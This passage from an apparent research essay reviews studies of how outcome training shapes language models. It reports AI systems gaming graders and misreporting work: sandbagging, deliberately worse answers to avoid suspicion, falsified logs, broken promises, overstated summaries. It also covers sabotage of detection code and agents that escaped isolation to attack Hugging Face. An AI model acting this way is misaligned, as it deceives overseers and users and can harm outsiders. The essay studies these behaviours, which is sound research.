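Most of this improvement would come from reaching an answer in time. Yang found the same pattern wherever token limits were tight. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Where they already had enough, training made the answers more reliable. Newly solvable problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted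 as newly solvable when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

Yang included ProRL v2, a model that had undergone prolonged training. At the limit used in its training, it improved on physics only because it finished more of its answers. But NVIDIA's largest reported gains were on logic puzzles, which Yang did not test, and eight attempts are too few to show that a model can never solve a problem. Both sets of results could be right if the starting models were already familiar with maths but not with some of the puzzles.

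Marks and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that support different sides. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are uncommon in their pre-training text, as one would expect if later training mostly draws out what is already there. Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch, so later training can apparently add abilities in some conditions. Neither study measured whether the models had acquired new aims.

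### How much a few tokens can change

Training may change a model's behavior substantially even when it changes very little of the text the model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and compared its top choice at every token with that of its outcome-trained version. They used the trained model's token only when the two choices differed.

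The base model was right in 10.0% of attempts, the trained model in 19.3%, and a combination of the two in 18.4%. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the combination's tokens, but this was enough to recover 90.5% of its advantage over the base model. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

The base model wrote almost everything in the experiment, which seems to favour the view that training draws out existing abilities. But every token taken from the trained model became part of the text that the base model continued, so a few tokens could determine where a response went, and the responses grew to nearly twice their usual length. When the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

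On the operating system view, "Alright" may be how a patient problem-solver begins, and the later tokens maintain that character. A router that intervened at a few points would produce similar results, so we can rule out only the idea that training had to replace most of the base model's machinery to improve performance.

### Agents that take many steps

Yue and colleagues tested tasks that a model answers in one go and suggested that training agents over many steps might lead to new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts at 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

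The starting model solved 77 of the sequential questions and the outcome-trained model solved 81, gaining 5 and losing 1. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own. The outcome-trained model also gained 5 and lost 1 on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. The two sets together give 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A model trained to imitate expert answers to the same training questions solved only 73 of the sequential questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that outcome training expands what agents can do, but they also find that it mostly favours strategies the starting model already had, especially strategies for using the information it found.

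The best evidence on persistence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). On four kinds of interactive task, including coding and database queries, the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. To find out why, the researchers put trained and base models in identical situations partway through coding tasks and FrozenLake, a game played on a grid, and compared their next actions.

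| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chooses the better action, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chooses the better action, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Trained model completes the task after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Base model completes the task after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The trained model's advantage came after something had gone wrong and late in long attempts. It was no better at choosing a typical step. During training on the coding task, the score for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few steps, the advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

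The argument from long tasks predicts this, because success on such tasks depends heavily on recovering from setbacks. It also implies that a trained agent may be better than its base model at repairing a broken program but no better, or even worse, at avoiding an irreversible mistake such as deleting the wrong database table.

These results also make it harder to distinguish adding abilities from drawing them out. Suppose a task takes 30 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task in about one attempt in five million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the figure to 90% per step, the model will complete about 4% of attempts. Training would then have made success on the whole task practically possible, even though the base model could already do each step more often than not.

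Zhu and colleagues measured something similar on a set of command-line tasks. The base model gave the trained model's individual actions nearly as much probability as it gave its own actions. But by the end of a successful run, the trained model's log-probability for the whole text was about 228 higher than the base model's, a factor of around $10^{99}$. Part of that difference may reflect wording rather than strategy, because the text includes the model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

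For a forecaster, the persistence matters more than what we call the change that produced it. A trained agent will get around more obstacles than we would expect from the text it learned from. The experiments don't show whether training made the Assistant a more determined character or built a tendency to recover that would operate under any character. The prompt supplied the goal in every task, so the agents may not have had any goals of their own.

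### Signs of something new inside the network

Interpretability research might settle this question if it found mechanisms that belong to no persona. So far it has mostly found continuity between base models and trained ones. Marks and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the network's activity that tracks how much a model is acting as the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When a model's activity was pushed away from the Assistant along this direction, the model seemed to stop identifying as an AI. Some emotional conversations shifted the activity the same way without any intervention.

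Some features appear only after post-training. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of features were new, but that count doesn't measure how much the new features affect behavior. A router that switches between characters might need only a handful. Marks and colleagues note that new features often respond to situations that call for refusal, false statements, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers between user and Assistant turns. These features seem to fit an Assistant with extra instructions better than a hidden planner. But a feature that detects when to refuse could belong to the character, a filter, or a router, and researchers cannot yet tell which.

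These comparisons also don't isolate outcome training. A finished assistant has also learned from imitation and from human preferences, and any of these stages could have produced the new features. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare snapshots of the model taken just before and just after outcome training.

### What a model writes outside the chat

An assistant's training covers almost only the Assistant's side of a conversation, so the model's behaviour elsewhere shows how far the effects of training spread. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the sentence as a line in a programmer's notebook file and added closing brackets and a Python version number instead of writing a poem. In their experience, trained models outside the chat format usually write much as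 base models do, with no sign of a consistent goal.

That is evidence against a network that pursues its own aims at every opportunity, but weaker evidence against aims that appear only in the settings where training reinforced them. An agent that had learned to seek reward in graded coding sessions would have no reward to gain from completing a notebook file, so its completions there could look just like a base model's.

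There are exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the heading of a document on making anthrax and the start of a numbered list, although nothing in the text indicated that the Assistant was speaking. A pure predictor would sometimes have continued the list.

The coin-flip experiment shows a subtler departure. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's announcement of the result, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near even. The researchers made the 50 versions by pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked, then swapping the sides of the coin, so a general liking for the word "heads" cannot explain the bias.

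Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of the bias for each of several views. On the shoggoth view, the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the model's portrayal of every other character, in which case the Assistant is still the only source of the preferences. Or the model may have learned to write stories in which things tend to go the Assistant's way, in which case the bias would be in the plot rather than in any character.

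Changing who benefits could separate some of these explanations. Suppose the prompt is a story in which a coin decides which of two tasks a human clerk must do, and the clerk prefers the one that the Assistant would dislike. The coin should land more often on the clerk's preferred task if the model only makes stories go well for their main character, and on the Assistant's preferred task if the Assistant's preferences have spread through the network. This test would not show whether a network with those preferences would ever plan to satisfy them, because predicting a convenient coin flip takes no planning.

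The experiment provides even less evidence about outcome training, because the bias in OLMo 3 came from training on preferred and rejected answers. The clearest sign that a model is no longer a pure predictor may therefore come from a different training stage than the one that makes agents persistent.

### A different answer for each behaviour

Because the stages differ in this way, we may need more than one account to predict a single model's behaviour. The base model supplies a range of characters, and preference training may have the most influence on which tasks the Assistant likes. Outcome training seems to have the most influence on how long an agent keeps going after a setback. We would then predict an agent's tone and refusals from its character, and its behaviour in the tenth hour of a repair job from what its training on long tasks rewarded.

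Researchers could test a claim of this mixed account by changing the character and keeping the task the same. They could ask a coding agent to play an intern who gives up easily, make one of its steps fail, and count how often it recovers, then repeat the test on a version of the model from before outcome training. If persistence is a trait of the Assistant, both versions should abandon the task about equally often when they play the intern. If the outcome-trained version keeps repairing the program even while saying, as the intern, that the job is hopeless, its persistence no longer depends on the character, and changing the agent's personality would do little to make it stop.

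## Do models act on what they believe is rewarded?

An agent that keeps repairing a program after every setback may be trying to help the user or to score well with the grader. This difference affects predictions when what the user wants differs from what the grader rewards. In those cases, a reward-seeker's behaviour should depend on what it believes the grader rewards, so we can look for reward-seeking by checking whether the model would act differently if that belief changed.

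### What written reasoning leaves open

Many models reason in writing before they act, and the meaning of some of that reasoning is clear. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the company's published report on its tests of the model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

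Most cases are less clear. Suppose the calendar agent writes that the hidden tests probably treat 1900 as a leap year, and then adds the special line. This looks like reward-seeking, but the agent might have added the line anyway because a test it could read was failing. If it adds the line without mentioning tests, it may still have done so because of its beliefs about the grader. To tell in either case, we would need to know what the agent would have done with a different belief, which its reasoning doesn't show.

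Models seem to act on beliefs they don't state. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The size of this difference is uncertain because another model labelled the transcripts, and Højmark and colleagues consider its labels noisy.

Very long reasoning causes the opposite problem. The same snapshots often switched between several theories of what a task was testing before they acted, so a sentence that seems to state a motive may not have affected the action.

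### Counting thoughts about graders

Written reasoning can still show how often a model thinks about graders. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of this by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They call the behaviour metagaming, after the tabletop-game term for using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. Guessing that a hidden evaluation will compare its answers counts as metagaming, but thinking about tests described in the prompt does not.

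The definition doesn't require the model to be right about the grader, or even to decide whether it is in training or in a test. In one transcript, o3 tried to work out how "the evaluation" and then "the training environment" would score its response, without distinguishing between the two.

The researchers measured metagaming by having another model read the reasoning in each sample and mark whether it contained any. They did this for successive checkpoints, or saved copies, from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that trained only capabilities and came before any safety training. The share of marked samples rose both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. A narrower behaviour, recognising that a task was an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although this stretch of training included no such tasks, and stayed at zero on the engineering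 tasks.

The rise in metagaming isn't explained by longer reasoning, which leaves more room for thoughts about graders. In one task, where an agent records measurements that exceed a required limit and can falsify its logs to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Successful cheating doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because the rate at which the model exploited its training tasks stayed very low over the same period.

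The model's incentives did affect how much it reasoned about being evaluated. In another task, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. As training went on, it reasoned more about being evaluated. When the researchers changed the rule so that low scores would block deployment, they saw no such increase.

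The model's vocabulary also changed. Late in training, it wrote more about "watchers", a "scoreboard" or an "aggregator", and more often used these words to mean something outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for nearly anything related to evaluation or AI safety. Searching the transcripts only for "grader" and "reward" would miss much of this reasoning.

More metagaming did not always mean worse behaviour. In one task, the model was asked to fill in a private survey about the powers it wanted and then give a copy to a safety board, which could refuse to grant those powers. Over training, the model considered more and more theories about what the task rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. So the counts show that o3 came to think about graders more, but not how much those thoughts affected what it did.

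### Putting the conflict in the prompt

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model what the grader rewards and see whether it acts accordingly. In a toy environment built for this, a hint about the reward contradicts a direct instruction. In one version, the user asks for a random odd number, but an apparently stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. Højmark and colleagues show a late o3 checkpoint reasoning that it should therefore give an even number, and answering 4.

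Across many versions of this environment, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt described doing so as misaligned, or included a warning that humans would read its reasoning if it did. In some transcripts, it concluded that the warning was a bluff. It also worked through a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

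But a model could follow the hint because it thinks the metadata shows what the developer really wants. To test this, Højmark and colleagues wrote prompts stating that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred another. Both o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader's style. The researchers placed the statement in three parts of the prompt, and in two of them the early checkpoint showed a stronger tendency than the late one.

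GPT-5.5 was even less consistent. When the conflict was in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in its two comparisons. Adding one line that encouraged it to think about the purpose of the task changed these figures to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, GPT-5.5 described the stated preference as a possible trap and chose the other style.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that such prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it, partly because the ranking of the o3 checkpoints contradicts their expectation that reward-seeking grows with outcome training. That expectation is what needs testing, so contradicting it is a poor reason to distrust a result. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a much better reason. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which could make it respond less to any preference stated in a prompt.

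### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The July 2026 experiment avoids these problems by changing the model's beliefs through training and then giving it ordinary tasks whose prompts don't state the conflict. Højmark and colleagues start with pairs of coding styles that work equally well. One pair is two ways to build a list in Python: in a single expression called a comprehension, or by adding the items one at a time in a loop. The other pairs are single and double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

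They then describe an imaginary world in which the grader that scores OpenAI's models rewards comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership wants loops. A language model expands each preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe only these preferences, because if they showed AI systems acting on them, a model might simply imitate those systems.

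One copy of the model trains on both sets of documents with the usual next-token loss. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and the leadership wants comprehensions. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, the grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of programs that have the feature $f$. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing party, in this case the leadership. The subscripts show what each prefers according to the documents, and $\neg f$ is the alternative to $f$.

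If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the percentages were reversed, the gap would be −40, in the leadership's favour. A model that writes comprehensions by reflex would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero for a model that aims only for working code, since both styles work.

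The documents need to give two parties opposing preferences because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model trying to help users might infer from the grader's preference for comprehensions that users wanted them too. It has less reason to do so if the documents state that users want loops.

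Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of programs with the feature in the first and second copies, the gap becomes

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

This scale helps when a model almost always or almost never uses a feature, because a percentage near 100 can't rise much further and one near 0 can't fall much further. A 10-point increase multiplies the odds by about 12 if it starts from 1%, but by only 1.5 if it starts from 50%.

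### Models with known aims

Before relying on this measure, we should check it on models whose aims we already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

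On three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and training moved it towards users on all four sets. That is plausible, but it makes the sign of a single gap less reliable evidence than the change in the gap between two versions of a model.

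A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit graders. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests on coding tasks, and they had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

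The documents never mentioned test files, and editing a test file is unrelated to how to build a list. If the model had learned only to edit test files, the gap should not have grown. The increase suggests that training on an exploitable grader can also teach a more general tendency to do what graders reward, at least on coding tasks.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other in every possible pair. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover the six pairs, with three coding features and two versions of each conflict. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and averaged the results.

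The grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability of an increase was almost 1 in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to what it read about every party's preferences.

The increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of longer programming exercises the probability that there was any increase was only 60–81%, depending on the opposing party. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

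Late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often while they worked, which might explain part of the rise. Among the longest fifth of reasoning transcripts on ten of the task sets, the early checkpoint mentioned something from the documents in about 1%, and the late checkpoint in about 11%. When the researchers counted only samples in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still appeared to grow. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any of those ten sets met this condition, so the check is weak.

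It is hard to say whether better recall is a flaw in the measurement or part of what it should measure, because we would expect a reward-seeker to think of the grader more often while coding. If the late checkpoint were only better at remembering documents, it should also have mentioned the preferences of users and the leadership, but it almost never did on the four task sets where the researchers counted such mentions.

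### When the grader rewards honesty

Quotation marks and loops matter little to anyone, so a model might follow the grader's preferences on them but still follow people's preferences when the stakes are higher. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the topic of the documents in a second experiment. For one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They swapped the two preferences for the other copy.

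In the test, an agent needs a restricted editing tool to complete a coding task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise. I calculated the log-odds from the rounded percentages.

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
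| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before the document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing, possibly because it already assumed this. The other copy broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though, according to its documents, the leadership wanted the task finished. So the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, whether or not that was honest.

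In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as a serious failure. After reasoning that the unit tests would fail if it was honest, it made the promise and used the tool anyway. In a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late checkpoint.

These results make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. One copy of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time, but the other copy's behaviour shows that this honesty depended on a belief about the grader. Someone who saw only the first copy might conclude that o3 had become honest. If a developer later changed the grader, or just led the model to think so, the honesty could disappear.

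### Grader awareness inside the network

Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader would check and adapted its answers accordingly. Anthropic has also searched its models' internal activity for beliefs about graders that the models do not write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the reinforcement-learning episodes it sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

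A model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness, so Anthropic tested whether the awareness affected Claude Fable 5's behaviour. The model's internal activity distinguished training environments that were easy to exploit from harder ones, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with graders, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so its awareness of graders had some effect on what it did.

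The effect was mostly superficial, according to Anthropic's system card. Suppressing the awareness reduced the habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, and Anthropic saw no large increase in serious misbehaviour. The awareness usually seemed to be only a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some episodes the model appeared to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader.

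Some of these coding habits also changed considerably when Anthropic made the training environments look more like ordinary use, although grader awareness fell modestly at most. This fits the idea that some habits depend directly on the context in which training reinforced them. The results for o3 and Fable 5 may differ because the models and their training differ, but the experiments also tested different things. Suppressing awareness shows what a model does when it thinks less about graders, while the contrastive experiment shows what it does when it thinks graders favor something else.

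### Other explanations for the gap

Training on thousands of documents may do more than change one belief. On a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b acted for the party they had learned to please in 67–72% of trials before this training and 37–46% afterwards, though still more often than they acted for anyone else. Redwood's version had learned to edit test files, but after the document training it did so in 2% of attempts, no more than the original model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the original did, 39% of the time against 16%, by adding special cases to its program.

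So the researchers were measuring models that their method had changed. This change can't easily explain the rise across o3's checkpoints, since they all trained on the same documents, but the late checkpoint may have reacted to the training differently. The models showed little sign of noticing that the documents were fictional. A search of about 80,000 samples found one in which a model considered this, though a model could have doubted the documents without writing that it did.

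The text-prediction account offers another explanation. If the Assistant is a character who believes that a good AI model satisfies its graders, it would write comprehensions in one copy and loops in the other, and it might break a promise in order to pass a test. Some of the documents also give an ordinary helpful character a reason to follow the grader. According to one, graders regard comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python, so an Assistant that wanted to write expert code might use them.

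By the behavioural definition, a character who reliably does what graders reward is motivated by reward, so the two accounts make the same prediction here. Their predictions differ if we change the character. For example, researchers could ask both copies to play a programmer who takes pride in ignoring style rules. If the gap between the copies disappears, it came from the Assistant character, and a forecaster should identify which character the model is playing before considering what the grader rewards.

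The gap also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include both a model that values reward for its own sake and a schemer that seeks it to avoid being modified. Another set of documents might help separate the two. If these taught a model that its scores no longer affected its training or deployment, a schemer would have no reason to keep following the grader, but a model that valued the score itself still would.

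Finally, none of the four o3 checkpoints had received safety training, which might have taught the model to put its developers' wishes above the grader's. The original gpt-oss-120b tended to favour the grader even though OpenAI had safety-trained it before release, so such training doesn't always remove the tendency. But gpt-oss-120b is a different model, and the evidence on how safety training affected o3 is mixed.

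OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on some of its alignment tests. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On the test where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. But on the log-falsification task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%.

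The last result could mean that the released model is honest for the reasons OpenAI intended, or that it still thinks about the grader but no longer writes those thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart when it published the figures. The contrastive method could help, because it doesn't depend on the model writing down its thoughts. If two copies of the released o3 learned opposite beliefs about the grader and both kept honest logs, that would be much better evidence of honesty than the absence of written thoughts about the grader.

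## How the accounts fare outside training

Højmark and colleagues could tell motives apart because they chose what each copy of a model believed. Forecasters need to predict behaviour in ordinary work, where nobody controls a model's beliefs this way. Models have now misbehaved in enough unfamiliar settings to provide a rougher check on the accounts. We have to reconstruct most of the predictions from each account's claims, which makes them easier to get right than forecasts made in advance.

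### After learning to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The researchers taught a pre-trained model ways to cheat on coding tests, through extra documents or through the prompt. They then gave it outcome training on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and the researchers tested how it behaved elsewhere.

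If the model had only learned habits, we would expect more cheating on similar tests and little other change. An outcome-seeker that aimed to pass tests would go to greater lengths to pass them, but would have no reason to become hostile. A reward-seeker would cheat wherever it expected the grader not to notice, and would gain nothing from helping a criminal. The persona account's prediction depends on what cheating implies about the person who cheats. Someone who cheats without permission is probably dishonest in other ways too, so we would expect misbehavior well beyond coding.

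The model's misbehavior spread beyond cheating. Its scores on the misalignment tests rose sharply at about the point in training where it learned to cheat. When it worked on code for a project on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims roughly half the time. It also cooperated with malicious users.

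Inoculation prompting gives the best evidence about the cause of the misalignment. Adding one line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of attempts. The model's actions and rewards were much the same, but the cheating no longer implied a dishonest author. Reward-seeking could explain the sabotage, since a weaker detector would let later copies cheat more, but it doesn't explain why the model helped malicious users or why permitting the cheating reduced the misalignment so much.

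The persona account fits another result less well. Anthropic gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chats but stayed misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools over many steps. A single character with stable traits should have improved in both. Defenders of the persona account could say the model had learned a second character for agentic work, but they would be adding that assumption after seeing the result. The habits account predicts the split more naturally, because the safety training covered only chats.

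Anthropic gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that rewarded cheating, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model. By comparison, OpenAI's o3 checkpoints came from a training run that nobody had set up to produce cheating. They reasoned more and more about graders, and they often misbehaved in tests. But OpenAI found no case of a checkpoint taking on a misaligned persona. It also gave the checkpoints some of Anthropic's tests, including the questions about goals, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning.

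The amount of rewarded cheating may explain the difference. Anthropic's model cheated successfully almost all the time by the end of training, whereas o3's rate of successful cheating stayed very low in this part of its training. If training changes the persona by reinforcing dishonest actions, o3's persona would have changed less because few such actions were reinforced. The reward-seeking account explains the o3 result just as easily, because a model can reason constantly about its grader without aiming to harm anyone.

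However, the two models also came from different developers and had different base models, prompts and training tasks. Only Anthropic's had been taught to cheat beforehand. To test whether rewarded cheating matters, researchers could train several copies of one model and change only the share of tasks that reward cheating. If the persona account is right, hostility should spread as that share rises, and the account's supporters should say in advance roughly what share will trigger it.

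### What daily users see

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes months of work mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He complains that they oversell incomplete work, play down problems, and sometimes cheat without saying so. Such behaviour is most useful for testing the accounts if we look at both the unprompted report and the answer to a direct question:

| Account | Unprompted report on work that is hard to check | Answer to "Did you do everything I asked?" |
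|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeking, aimed at the requested result | Lists what is missing | Truthful |
| Outcome-seeking, aimed at apparent success | Hides what is missing | "Yes", unless the user could easily find out |
| Reward-seeking | Depends on what the model thinks graders notice | Depends on whether it thinks graders reward candour |
| Text prediction | Candid, if the Assistant is honest | Truthful, if the Assistant is honest |
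| Learned habits | Confident, if training rewarded confident reports | Depends on what training rewarded for such questions |

Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it presented the leftover code as an advantage because the old versions remained available. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said no. Another agent ran a script to set up some computers, saw error messages, and reported that the job was done. It could describe the failure as soon as he asked.

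The models' reports look like attempts to appear successful, but their answers to direct questions don't, since an agent that consistently wanted to look successful would have had a reason to bluff. This behaviour fits a model with separate habits of writing confident summaries and answering direct questions truthfully. It also fits a reward-seeker that treats the new question as a new episode with a different grader. Greenblatt attributes such behaviour to a drive towards apparent success mixed with narrower motivations, and suspects that these work more like unconscious impulses than like a plan.

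The agents' honesty also had limits. Greenblatt set up a check that let an agent stop only after it had written that it had finished everything on a list, and agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they cited deadlines that didn't exist, but even a hint from a human user made them much more responsive. The same model may therefore be candid with a person and evasive with an automated check, in which case an account that assigns it one level of honesty would mispredict its behavior with one of them.

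Greenblatt also noticed a pattern in when the models stopped early. Opus 4.5, which could hold about 200,000 tokens of text at once, often declared a task finished just before it reached that limit, perhaps because training had penalized attempts that ran over. Opus 4.6 can hold a million tokens, but it tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. That is sooner than it would need to stop just to avoid the limit, but much later than if it had simply kept the older model's stopping point.

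He acknowledges that his experience is atypical because his tasks are often hard to check and near the limit of the models' abilities. On some kinds of task he has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, but he doesn't know how well that rate generalizes. He also can't easily compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, because his tasks changed when the new model came out.

Other users are more satisfied, including nostalgebraist, who uses GPT-5.6 Sol. Some people have told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent Codex oversells its work less than Claude does, though it is less competent on loosely specified tasks. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best aligned so far on nearly every dimension it can measure. Greenblatt doubts that such measurements cover the work he does. He points out that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly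 told not to, roughly as often as earlier models.

That rate applies to impossible tasks, which most users rarely set. For everyday use, OpenAI has published figures on a related behaviour, reasoning about outside graders or oversight. After manual review, it confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of assistant turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures make it unlikely that models often write about graders during ordinary work, but they are little evidence about overclaiming, since a model can overclaim without reasoning about graders.

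Greenblatt and two other heavy users report similar problems in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, and it produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data when it drew up a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third summarised an agent's change to someone else's software without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The group did not notice Sol lying, and the errors may come from poor judgement, but users who rely on such summaries would be misled whatever the cause.

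### The Hugging Face incident

The transcripts came from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified software weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions forbade getting the flag any other way and warned that an agent that did so would fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

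Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

The accounts would have given different predictions for an agent with an impossible task. An outcome-seeker that wanted a legitimate solution would try hard and then report that there was none, while one that wanted to pass the test would look for another way to pass. A reward-seeker would study how the test was scored. A model playing an honest Assistant would stop and explain, but it might instead play a contestant in a hacking competition. An agent with only habits would repeat tricks that had worked in training, such as searching for the answer online.

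None of this is a forecast that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company together. Cotra, who had warned about the training game, helped investigate the incident, and her essay about it in Planned Obsolescence is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An account can make an event easy to explain even when its best-informed supporters did not expect it.

### What the agents were after

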